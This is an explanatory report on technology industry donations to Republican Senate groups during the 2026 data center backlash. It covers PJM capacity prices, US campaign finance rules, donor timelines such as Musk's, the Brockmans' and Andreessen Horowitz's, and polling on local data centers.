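# Technology industry money and the Republican Senate campaign during the 2026 data center backlash

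## Data centers, and how their backers can pay for Senate campaigns

A week before the US congressional elections, Jesse Valentine reported that three groups supporting Republican Senate candidates had together received millions of dollars from Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and other backers of data center construction (*Fearing Data Center Backlash, Tech Oligarchs Pour Millions Into GOP Campaign*, National Memo, October 27, 2026). Another report said that the Democrats' main House super PAC was attacking Republicans over data center money while taking more than $10 million from donors with ties to the same industry. Both claims depend on US campaign finance law, which treats a company, its employees' political fund and its president as separate donors with separate limits.

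A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services and AI systems. Demand for data centers jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, because chatbots and similar products take a lot of computing power to train and run. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reported for the Associated Press that Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to put more than $700 billion into US data centers in 2026. The companies need large tracts of land, so they have moved into rural areas, where ranchers and farmers have joined environmental groups in objecting to the water use, pollution and loss of farmland. Building trades unions support the projects because their members get the construction jobs, and President Donald Trump supports them too, citing jobs and tax revenue. Journalists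 call the opposition the data center backlash, and electricity bills are one of its main grievances.

### How a data center can raise other people's electricity bills

Data centers use roughly 4.5 percent of US electricity, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects their share to reach 9.5 to 15 percent by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). Households and data centers on the same grid compete for power from the same plants and share many fixed costs, so one customer's demand can raise another's bill.

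The clearest case is PJM Interconnection, the company that runs the high-voltage grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a safety margin, and holds an auction in which power plant owners offer to make their plants available. The payment for this availability, called capacity, is separate from the price of the electricity. Large new data centers raise the forecast, so PJM has to buy more capacity. If developers cannot build plants fast enough, the price rises for all the capacity in the auction, including the part that serves households.

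In July 2026 PJM (2026) announced that its latest auction had cleared at the maximum allowed price, $325 per megawatt per day. For the 138,318 megawatts PJM bought, that comes to $16.4 billion a year, and each dollar added to the daily price would add about $50 million. PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, and new plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 525 megawatts. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives earlier prices of $28.92 for the year that began in June 2024, then $269.92, $329.17 and $333.44. The last two were also set by a temporary cap and would otherwise have been higher.

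Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's market, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion, or 38 percent, and for $29.4 billion over the last four auctions. These costs do not pass straight through to bills. Some utilities own power plants or hold long-term contracts, which shield them from the auction price. PJM also notes that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are only a portion of a retail bill. The July 2026 price covers the twelve months from June 2028, according to *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers* (Egan, 2026), so no voter had paid it by the election. But earlier increases had already taken effect. The price was $269.92 from June 2025 to May 2026 and rose to $329.17 in June 2026.

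Data centers can raise other customers' bills in two more ways. Their extra demand makes grid operators use more expensive generators, which raises the hourly wholesale price for every buyer. A very large data center may also need new substations and transmission lines, and utilities recover the cost of these through rates that state regulators approve. Other customers pay part of that cost unless the regulator assigns it to the data center, and they pay more if the utility builds the equipment and the data center never opens. Several states have therefore tried to make data centers pay for their own electricity supply.

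Sharing fixed costs can also benefit customers. If a utility sells more electricity over the same wires, each kilowatt-hour has to cover less of the wires' cost. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that this was the stronger effect in the United States from 2015 to 2024. The three work at EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities largely fund. Developers may choose places where power is already cheap, which would make data centers look harmless even if they raised prices. To correct for this, the study used the length of the 1947 interstate highway plan in each state. Fiber-optic cable later followed the highways, and data centers followed the cable, but the old road plan should have little other influence on today's electricity prices. Using this method, they estimated that doubling data center capacity lowered residential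 prices by about 3.5 percent.

Watten and colleagues warn that the finding comes from a period of fairly modest construction and may not hold where power plants, turbines or transformers are scarce. That warning matters here because their data end in 2024, and PJM's customers did not face the first of the high capacity prices until June 2025. Other national evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the energy consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates after a county got its first data center. It also cites Lawrence Berkeley research in which the PJM region was an exception to a generally reassuring pattern.

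The National Memo's statement that data centers have contributed to rising utility costs is well supported for PJM's territory since 2025, but doubtful for the country as a whole over the previous decade. That territory includes Ohio and parts of Michigan and North Carolina, three states that each elected a senator in November 2026.

### Party committees and super PACs

The three Republican groups in the National Memo's report fall into two legal categories. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) is a party committee, an official arm of the Republican Party that works to elect Republicans to the Senate. Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina chaired it for the 2026 elections. A party committee may help its candidates directly and plan advertising with them, but the law limits how much each donor may give it and bars companies from giving.

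The Senate Leadership Fund (SLF) and MAGA Inc. are super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums, including from companies, but may not give money to candidates or plan their advertising with them. SLF is allied with the Republican leadership of the Senate. MAGA Inc. began in 2022 to support candidates Trump had endorsed, became the leading super PAC behind his 2024 campaign, and has kept raising money since. It is mainly a Trump group and spends on Senate races only when it chooses to. The third group is not a super PAC and cannot legally take a company's money, although political shorthand can easily give all three that label.

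House Majority PAC (HMP), the Democratic group in the other report, is also a super PAC. It is allied with the House Democratic leadership and spends on House races. The group said in *HMP Announces $272 Million in 2026 TV and Digital Reservations* (2026) that it had booked advertising in 68 media markets, with nearly 80 percent of the reservations in districts it hoped to take from Republicans.

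Super PACs exist because of two court decisions in 2010. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission (FEC)*, the US Supreme Court decided that preventing corruption cannot justify limits on independent expenditures, meaning spending on a campaign message without the candidate's involvement. This freed companies to spend their own funds on such messages. Two months later, a federal appeals court extended this reasoning to donors in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. According to the FEC's summary (2010), the court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can donations to a group that does nothing else, so the government may not limit them. The court still required federal campaigns and committees to report their donors and spending to the FEC, because the public has an interest in knowing who pays for speech about a candidate.

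Companies have used this freedom more heavily in recent years. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) counts $1.58 billion in reported corporate spending on federal elections since 2010. Nearly a third of it came in the 2026 cycle, with the election still months away. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate political spending, but its figures for 2026 come from FEC records.

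### The legal routes for a company and its executives

A company may set up a political action committee (PAC) and pay its running costs, but the money the PAC contributes must come from individuals. Political Law Briefing's *Forming a Corporate Political Action Committee* explains that the company may ask its salaried managers, its shareholders and their families for voluntary gifts of up to $5,000 a year each. The company may not pay them back through a bonus or an expense account. An established company PAC usually qualifies as a "multicandidate" committee, based on how many people give to it and how many candidates it supports. That status determines its contribution limits.

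Officers, directors, founders and investors may give their own money like anyone else. The FEC's *Contribution limits for party committees* lists an individual's limit for 2025 and 2026 as $44,300 a year to a national party committee. It also lists a larger limit, which news reports often leave out, of $132,900 a year to each additional account the committee keeps for a particular purpose. The NRSC has two of these accounts, one for recounts and other legal proceedings and one for headquarters buildings. A third, for the presidential nominating convention, is open only to the party's main national committee. A multicandidate PAC may give $15,000 a year to the main account and $45,000 a year to each additional one.

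**A company gift to a super PAC.** A company may not give its own funds to a party committee at all, as the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to a party committee* makes clear, but it may give any amount to a super PAC. (Some investment firms are partnerships, to which different rules apply. A partnership may give to a party, and the gift counts against the partners' personal limits as well as its own.)

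The FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* explains that a federal contractor may not give even to a super PAC from the start of negotiations until it has completed the contract. This ban can cover a technology company that sells cloud computing or AI services to a federal agency, but its officers and employees may still give their own money. The FEC regards parent companies and their subsidiaries as separate entities, according to Taft's *Contractor Campaign Contributions Post-Citizens United*, so a parent company may in principle give while its subsidiary holds the contract.

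Data center backers can give to some nonprofits that may spend on politics without publicly naming their donors, usually social welfare groups, or 501(c)(4)s, and trade associations, or 501(c)(6)s. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) with ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that backs candidates of both parties and is funded by AI investors and executives. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported in August that Build American AI had about $50 million on hand and would begin a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, has set up advocacy groups in eight states with names such as Virginia Connects. Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) counted nearly 54 million YouTube views for the groups' advertisements in five of those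 states.

Advertising of this kind may never appear in FEC records if it names no federal candidate. A nonprofit can also name a candidate on television shortly before an election without telling viewers how to vote. In that case it has to disclose only the donors who gave specifically for those advertisements, according to Tech Influence Watch, a project that tracks AI and cryptocurrency money. Donors who gave for general purposes stay anonymous. Any total drawn from FEC reports is therefore a minimum for the industry's political spending.

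### What the Supreme Court changed in June 2026

The NRSC was the lead plaintiff in a case that changed these rules four months before the election. Federal law had long limited how much a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates, for example on an advertisement that party and candidate planned together. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the 2026 cap ranged from $130,600 to $4,071,800 per Senate candidate, depending on the state's voting-age population. The NRSC, its House counterpart and two Republican politicians, including JD Vance, sued in 2022. They lost in the appeals court, which considered itself bound by a 2001 Supreme Court decision upholding the caps.

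On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the 2001 decision and struck down the caps in a 6–3 ruling written by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court opens floodgates to more coordinated campaign spending*. The old argument for the caps was that a donor could get around the limit on gifts to a candidate by giving a larger sum to the party, which would then spend it as the candidate wished. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports the majority's view that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official acts, or its appearance, and that other rules already guard against that. Contribution limits cap what each donor gives, disclosure makes the gifts public, and a gift that a donor earmarks for one candidate counts against the limit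 for that candidate.

*NRSC v. FEC* lets a party spend as much as it likes on advertisements that its candidates help to plan. It did not change the limits on what anyone may give to a party, and Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) expressly says this of both individuals and company PACs. An executive may give a Senate candidate $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, plus $44,300 a year to the NRSC's main account, which the NRSC may now spend on such advertisements without limit. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in the Skadden note *NRSC v. FEC*, suggest that the ruling may make parties more appealing to donors. That seems right for people who give tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, but somebody who wants to give $5 million still has to go to a super PAC.

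### A worked example

Suppose a technology company, its PAC and its president each want to give as much as possible to the NRSC and SLF in a single year. The president can give the NRSC up to $310,100, made up of $44,300 plus two payments of $132,900. The PAC can give it up to $105,000, made up of $15,000 plus two payments of $45,000.

| Donor | Most it can give the NRSC in a year | Most it can give SLF in a year |
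|---|---|---|
| The company, from its own funds | $0 | No limit ($0 if it is a federal contractor) |
| The company's PAC | $105,000 | No limit, but only from money that employees and shareholders gave |
| The company's president | $310,100 | No limit |

Most of the money in the NRSC column is reserved for legal costs or buildings. Only $44,300 of the president's $310,100 goes into the account that pays for ordinary campaigning.

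A sentence such as "Amazon gave the NRSC millions" therefore cannot describe Amazon's own funds, since the legal maximum is zero. It cannot describe Amazon's PAC either, which could give at most $210,000 over 2025 and 2026 together. People connected with a company could reach such a sum, but several of them would have to give heavily. Even $2 million over the two years would take the full amount from the PAC and the full amount from three executives, at $620,200 each. (Spouses have limits of their own, so a married couple can give twice as much.)

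The National Memo wrote that the three groups had "collectively" received millions, which is quite possible under the law because SLF and MAGA Inc. can accept checks of any size. The article did not specify who wrote the checks, a distinction that also matters to the companies. Public Citizen notes that OpenAI has sought to distance itself from the political activities of its executives, including its president, Greg Brockman.

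### What voters could know before November 3

National party committees such as the NRSC must report to the FEC every month in an election year, while super PACs may choose monthly or quarterly reports, according to the FEC's *Supplemental filing information for PACs and parties (2026)*. The deadlines below come from the FEC's *2026 Monthly reports* and *2026 Quarterly reports*.

| Date of the gift | Monthly filers report it by | Quarterly filers report it by |
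|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | August 20 | October 15 |
| August 2026 | September 20 | October 15 |
| September 2026 | October 20 | October 15 |
| October 1 to 14 | October 22 | October 22, if the committee was active in the election in those two weeks |
| October 15 to November 23 | December 3 | December 3 |

The last two rows matter most for the reports of late October. According to the FEC's *Pre- and Post-General Reports (2026)*, the final report before the election covered activity through October 14, twenty days before the vote. A $10 million gift to SLF on that day would have appeared in public records by October 22, but the same gift a day later could have stayed out of them until December 3, a month after the election. The National Memo's article of October 27 could therefore draw on regular reports only for gifts made up to October 14.

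Spending was easier to track than donations. Committees have to report large independent expenditures within 24 or 48 hours, so in the last days of October anyone could see that a super PAC was paying for advertisements in a Senate race, but not who had just given it the money. Tech Influence Watch warns that, for this reason, some committees on its site appear to have spent more than they raised. Regular donors to an undisclosed-donor nonprofit generally do not appear in FEC reports either before or after an election.

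## The first large gifts, January 2025 to spring 2026

Technology companies and their executives were giving to Trump and to Republican groups more than a year before data centers became an issue in Senate races. The earliest money went to Trump's second inauguration, on January 20, 2025. An inaugural committee pays for ceremonies and parties, not campaigns, and companies may give to it from their own funds. Massoglia (2025), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, lists gifts of $1 million each from Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, and $750,000 from Microsoft. Claypool (2026), in *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, counted $35 million from technology companies, excluding cryptocurrency firms, and their executives, about 15 percent of the $239 million the inauguration raised.

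OpenAI's supposed share of this money was a personal gift from its CEO, Sam Altman. The headline of the Associated Press story *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country into the age of* (2024) attributed the $1 million to OpenAI, but the story itself described a personal donation. Explaining the gift, Altman said of Trump, "I am eager to support his efforts to ensure America stays ahead." Reports on much larger sums also confuse companies with their executives.

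### The first checks to MAGA Inc.

About a week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, an eye-scanning company Altman co-founded, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million. According to Public Citizen, UnitedHealthcare was the only other company to give MAGA Inc. at least as much between the election and the inauguration. Public Citizen also quotes Altman as later saying he "would love to see money out of politics in general." Massoglia found no other contribution from Tools for Humanity in federal records.

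Tools for Humanity is not a data center company, so its $5 million counts as data center money only if one treats Altman's businesses as a single donor. There is some case for doing so, because Altman joined Trump the day after the inauguration to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI data centers.

The next donor was Marc Andreessen, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. The firm invests in both AI and cryptocurrency companies. MAGA Inc.'s *Itemized Receipts* (2025) list $500,000 from Andreessen on February 3, 2025, and another $2.5 million on March 31. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) gave $1 million in the first half of 2025, the news site NOTUS reported.

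These sums were ordinary by MAGA Inc.'s standards. The Brennan Center calculated in *Unprecedented Big Money Surge for Super PAC Tied to Trump* (2025) that the group raised $198.9 million between the November 2024 election and the end of June 2025, 96 percent of it from donors who gave more than $1 million. Groups supporting Joe Biden had raised $32.5 million by the same point in 2021.

Andreessen Horowitz and its partners also gave to the two Senate groups. Follow the Crypto, a site that tracks political money from the cryptocurrency industry, lists $6 million to MAGA Inc., $1.75 million to SLF and $479,534 to the NRSC by spring 2026. Two or three partners could have given the NRSC that much personally within the limits on gifts to parties. People at the firm also gave the Democrats' Senate committee $188,600, a little under 40 percent of what the NRSC got.

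The SLF figure is uncertain. Public Citizen lists no gift from the firm to SLF, but it lists $1.65 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, the equivalent super PAC for House Republicans. Follow the Crypto lists only $150,000 to that fund. The sums are close enough that one of the two sources may have listed the same money under the wrong committee. Even the higher figure is only 1 percent of the $175.4 million SLF had raised by the end of March 2026.

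### Elon Musk's $10 million to SLF

Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, gave SLF far more. On June 27, 2025, he gave $5 million each to SLF, MAGA Inc. and the Congressional Leadership Fund, according to Schouten's *Elon Musk gave $15 million to Republican allies just before announcing his*. The timing was odd because Musk was feuding with Trump over a spending bill and announced a new political party a few days later. He gave SLF another $5 million in mid-December, Attack of the Fanboy reported.

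This was the first $10 million of the 2026 cycle, but Musk had also given SLF $10 million for the 2024 elections (Fortune, 2024). A repeat gift from a Republican donor can be explained without a new motive, and Musk gave none connected with data centers in his public remarks. In May 2025 he promised to do "a lot less" political spending. He later wrote that "America is toast if the radical left wins," according to MEAWW's *Elon Musk donates $10M to back Nate Morris in Kentucky GOP Senate*, which also reported a separate $10 million for a candidate in Kentucky's Republican Senate primary.

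Musk gave the money personally. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, is a federal contractor and could not have given to SLF.

The $10 million was 5.7 percent of what SLF had raised by the end of March 2026, based on totals in *GOP's Outside-Money Edge Is Being Built by Billionaires, Oil, and Crypto* (Moore, 2026). Miriam Adelson, whose fortune comes from casinos, had given $30 million, and the investor Paul Singer had given $14.5 million. SLF's largest source was One Nation, its affiliated nonprofit, which had given it nearly $46.5 million, more than a quarter of the total, without naming the original donors. Some of that money could have come from the technology industry. The named gifts from Musk and Andreessen Horowitz make up about 7 percent of the total.

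### How Leading the Future works

In August 2025 some of the same donors set up their own political organization, Leading the Future. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) reported its launch on August 25 and its stated aim of supporting "policies that unlock the transformative and economic benefits of AI." Besides Andreessen Horowitz, the early backers were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Brockman's wife, Anna, gave jointly with him. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* that the group planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

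Almost all the money came from two sources. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers August to December 2025 and lists $50.1 million in contributions:

- $25 million on August 22 from a16z Capital Management, an Andreessen Horowitz company, with half credited to Andreessen and half to Horowitz
- $25 million on September 12 from the Brockmans, who gave $12.5 million each
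- $100,000 from Perplexity

Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). That brought total contributions to $75.1 million by the end of March. By then, the two investors had paid the full $50 million they pledged at the launch, and the Brockmans had paid half of their pledge.

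The main super PAC passes money to two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each received $5 million on December 15, 2025. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that each received another $10 million in the spring. The main super PAC also gave $500,000 in October 2025 to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit.

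The network copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry. In the 2024 elections, crypto companies put more than $170 million into congressional races, much of it through a super PAC called Fairshake. According to Public Citizen, a few companies fund a super PAC devoted to their own industry, which then supports friendly candidates and attacks critics in both parties' primaries. In the general election it may back either party's candidate. The threat of a large attack also gives sitting members of Congress a reason to avoid offending the industry. Massoglia reports that crypto groups spent $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno win a Senate seat in Ohio, and $10 million each for two Democrats who won in Michigan and Arizona.

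Leading the Future also shares some backers and leaders with Fairshake. Andreessen Horowitz had been one of Fairshake's top donors. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Fairshake and a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, who was digital director of Mitt Romney's Republican presidential campaign. By February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) had described the AI donors' plan as a deliberate attempt to build on crypto's success in 2024.

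A gift to this network therefore serves a different purpose from a gift to SLF. SLF wants a Republican majority and will defend a Republican senator in a close race whatever the senator thinks about AI. Leading the Future chooses candidates by their position on AI and will spend even where control of Congress is not at stake. In the June 2026 Democratic primary for a safely Democratic House seat in Manhattan, it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored a New York law on AI safety. Groups that favor stricter AI rules, including one backed by the AI company Anthropic, spent $19 million for Bores. Neither side got everything it wanted, because Micah Lasher, whom neither had backed, won and promised not to take cues from them, as Fortune (2026) reported. None of this spending could have helped a Republican Senate candidate, so adding Leading the Future's full budget to the Republican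 groups' totals would greatly overstate the industry's support for the party.

### The Brockmans' gift and OpenAI's position

In September 2025 the Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., again in two gifts of $12.5 million. They had almost no history as political donors. Before that month, Greg Brockman's largest federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

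The Brockmans' $25 million gift was about a quarter of the $102 million that Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported for MAGA Inc. in the second half of 2025, and 7.3 percent of the $342 million that Public Citizen counts for the whole cycle through March 2026. Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency exchange, had given $35 million. Moore reported that MAGA Inc. still held $312.3 million at the end of March. It had hardly begun to spend, so the Brockmans' money had done little for any Senate candidate by then.

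Greg Brockman explained the couple's giving in a post on New Year's Eve. He praised Trump's "willingness to engage directly with the AI community" and said the donations reflected "support for policies that advance American innovation," according to Lubin in *Trump’s biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member*. He also argued that the United States "must work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" on AI. The passages that Lubin and NOTUS quote do not mention data centers or the Senate.

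OpenAI says the Brockmans made these gifts on their own behalf. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, 2026, the company wrote that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It added that employees who donate speak for themselves and that "[n]o outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." Gizmodo found only a handful of donors among OpenAI's other executives in 2025, mostly giving a few thousand dollars to candidates of both parties.

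Federal records do not list OpenAI among Leading the Future's donors for 2025, which supports the company's claim of financial separation from the group. Other evidence weakens the claim of separation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on the creation of Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that people in AI policy believe Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead it, and that neither organization denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May 2026 that OpenAI was one of four entities funding the project and that "the corporate funders all have a say."

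OpenAI and Leading the Future rejected this account. A spokesperson for Leading the Future said that none of its groups had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Build American AI does not disclose its donors, so public records cannot show whether OpenAI has given it money.

That dispute concerns Leading the Future. Transformer presents no evidence that OpenAI had a part in the gift to MAGA Inc., the one that matters for Republican groups. But Claypool lists the $25 million under "OpenAI and executives," which headline writers could easily shorten to "OpenAI."

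### Meta's state super PACs

Meta committed $65 million of its own money to super PACs that work outside federal elections, to counter state lawmakers who support regulating AI, according to Public Citizen. Massoglia describes two groups, one for California and one for state candidates across the country. The California group is called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, or META California, Particle News reported.

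A company worried about regulation had reason to focus on the states, because Congress had passed no general law on AI while state legislatures were writing their own. States and local governments also decide most of what a data center developer needs, including zoning, tax breaks and electricity rates, although the stated purpose of Meta's groups was to influence AI rules. The $65 million is more than all Big Tech and AI companies together had given to federal super PACs by March 2026. It does not appear in FEC totals, and it was not for the Republican Senate campaign.

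### What the companies themselves gave

Public Citizen's tally is the best measure of how much of the federal money came from companies. The group used FEC records through the first quarter of 2026 to add up contributions of $5,000 or more from for-profit corporations to super PACs and "hybrid" PACs, which combine a super PAC with a separate account for limited gifts to candidates. The totals exclude executives' personal gifts, so they don't include money from Musk or the Brockmans. They also exclude state groups and nonprofits that don't disclose their donors.

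By this count, companies of all kinds had given $517 million, including $189 million from crypto companies, $60 million from Big Tech and AI companies, and $46 million from online betting companies. Of the Big Tech and AI money, $50.1 million went to Leading the Future and $6 million to MAGA Inc. That left about $4 million for all other federal super PACs combined, including SLF, and $1.65 million of that came from Andreessen Horowitz.

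The $6 million for MAGA Inc. matches the gifts from Tools for Humanity and AMD. It was 5 percent of the $120.6 million that MAGA Inc. had received from companies, while the crypto industry gave $56.2 million. Neither Amazon nor Meta is among the ten largest corporate donors from these industries, each of which gave at least $5 million. If either company gave SLF or MAGA Inc. a substantial amount from its own funds, it must have done so after March 2026.

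The $50.1 million for Leading the Future needs more care. It matches $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz plus Perplexity's $100,000, so it depends almost entirely on counting the investment firm's money as corporate. Leading the Future reported the first $25 million as coming from a company but attributed it to Andreessen and Horowitz personally, as the rules for partnerships require. If the firm's gifts to Leading the Future count as executive gifts instead, the total for Big Tech and AI companies falls from $60 million to about $10 million. (The network's own total for 2025 was also $50.1 million, but this is a coincidence. That figure includes the Brockmans and only the first of the two $25 million gifts from Andreessen Horowitz.)

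Claypool, the research director at Public Citizen, used a broader count of technology companies, executives and investors and found a much larger total of $134 million for Trump and Republicans in the 2026 elections. More than half of that, $70 million, came from Musk and his companies. Another $16 million came from Jeff and Janine Yass, longtime Republican donors whom Claypool includes because Jeff Yass invested in TikTok's parent company. Both totals are defensible, but the larger one mostly reflects the politics of a few very rich people.

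### Which gifts came before the backlash

The table puts the main gifts in date order and compares each with what the recipient had raised by the end of March 2026.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Share of recipient's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity (company gift) | MAGA Inc. | $5 million | 1.5% |
| February and March 2025 | Marc Andreessen | MAGA Inc. | $3 million | 0.9% |
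| June 2025 | Elon Musk | MAGA Inc. | $5 million | 1.5% |
| June 2025 | Elon Musk | SLF | $5 million | 2.9% |
| August 2025 | Andreessen and Horowitz, through their firm | Leading the Future | $25 million | 33% |
| September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | 33% |
| September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | 7.3% |
| December 2025 | Elon Musk | SLF | $5 million | 2.9% |
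| Early 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | 33% |

The inauguration gifts and every 2025 gift in the table came before the backlash of 2026, so none of them can have been a response to it. This matters for the claim that fear of the backlash drove technology donors to fund the Republican campaign. The Brockmans' $25 million, the largest gift in the table to a Republican group, reached MAGA Inc. more than a year before the election.

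The donors may have cared about data centers even at these early dates. Stargate was public from January 2025, and customers in PJM's territory began to face sharply higher capacity prices that June. A donor in September 2025 could have wanted a friendly government for a huge construction program and expected local objections to it, but could not have been reacting to Senate campaigns about data centers, because the campaigns had not yet taken up the issue.

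It is less clear whether the $25 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave in early 2026 was a response to the backlash. Bloomberg Government reported in February that voters were increasingly worried that AI would raise energy costs, and the investors may have had that in mind. But Bloomberg Government linked the money to the industry's fight against state AI rules, and the money went to a network that supports both parties. Some of the smaller gifts from the firm's partners to the NRSC and SLF could also date from those months. Musk's next large gifts to Republican groups came in September 2026, when the backlash was well under way.

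## The backlash reaches Senate races and Republicans ask the companies for help, summer 2026

Opposition to data centers started in the places where companies wanted to build them. Residents complained about water, farmland, electricity bills, noise, light at night and secretive developers. These disputes had already upset local elections by July 2026, when *‘The most cross-partisan issue I’ve ever seen in my life’* (Levy, 2026) described their spread to campaigns for governor and senator. Texas counties have no zoning authority, so residents who wanted to stop a project, many of them rural Republicans, had to turn to the state government. The founders of a protest group in Lubbock said they might not vote for the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who had courted the industry.

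Data centers became an issue in Senate races even though senators have much less say than governors over what gets built. The federal government "doesn't really play a role" in permitting them, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Some Democrats wanted the federal government to intervene. Abdul El-Sayed called for a federal moratorium on new construction days before winning the Senate primary in Michigan, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*. Republican candidates had to decide whether to agree with Trump, who kept promoting data centers. In Ohio, Republican Senator Jon Husted had helped bring data centers to the state in an earlier job.

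### What pollsters found

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reported that 71 percent of adults opposed building AI data centers where they lived, while about a quarter were in favor. Gallup asked the question for the first time in March 2026. Fewer adults, 53 percent, opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and that figure has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. In a follow-up survey, half of data center opponents mentioned the resources the centers use, mainly water and energy, and about one in five mentioned economic harm such as higher utility bills.

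In October, a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 66 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in the country and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. WOND's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which gives the full results, reports that 81 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans opposed a local data center. Opposition was higher in rural areas (78 percent) than in cities (69 percent). But 53 percent of "MAGA Republicans," Trump's firmest supporters, favored building more data centers in the country.

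A friendlier description of a data center could reverse the result. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) told voters that data centers power the high-speed internet behind remote work, education, telehealth and streaming, and 49 percent then favored one in their community while 40 percent opposed it. The question did not mention AI, but that probably explains little of the difference. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tested descriptions with and without AI. Opposition to building data centers nationally was 55 percent when the description mentioned AI and 51 percent when it did not, and answers about local projects barely differed. The list of everyday benefits probably had more effect, which gives the industry some reason to think advertising could help.

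Poll results also varied with whether people were offered a neutral answer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 49 percent were opposed in February and March, far below Gallup's figure for roughly the same weeks. But Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, and only 21 percent were in favor. Among those who took a side, 70 percent were opposed, which is close to Gallup's result.

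Annenberg's figure then rose to 61 percent by early summer, while views of AI itself hardly changed. Politico's *Poll* (2026) asked about data centers within three miles of the respondent's home and found that opposition rose from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October. Yet Gallup in March and ABC in October, using questions that left few people undecided, got results only one point apart. Some of the increase in opposition may therefore have come from people who already leaned against data centers and became more certain.

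The table shows how the main questions differed. The figure in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) comes from a survey for Heatmap Pro, a company that tracks energy projects.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What the question covered | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | AI data centers in your area | 71% |
| Napolitan News Service | May 5–6 | 1,000 registered voters | One in your community, described as powering the internet | 40% |
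| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New ones in your area, with a neutral answer | 61% |
| Heatmap Pro, in TechRadar | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | One near your community | 75% |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, in WOND | October 9–13 | 2,545 adults | New ones in the US | 66% |
| The same poll | October 9–13 | 2,545 adults | One in your community | 72% |

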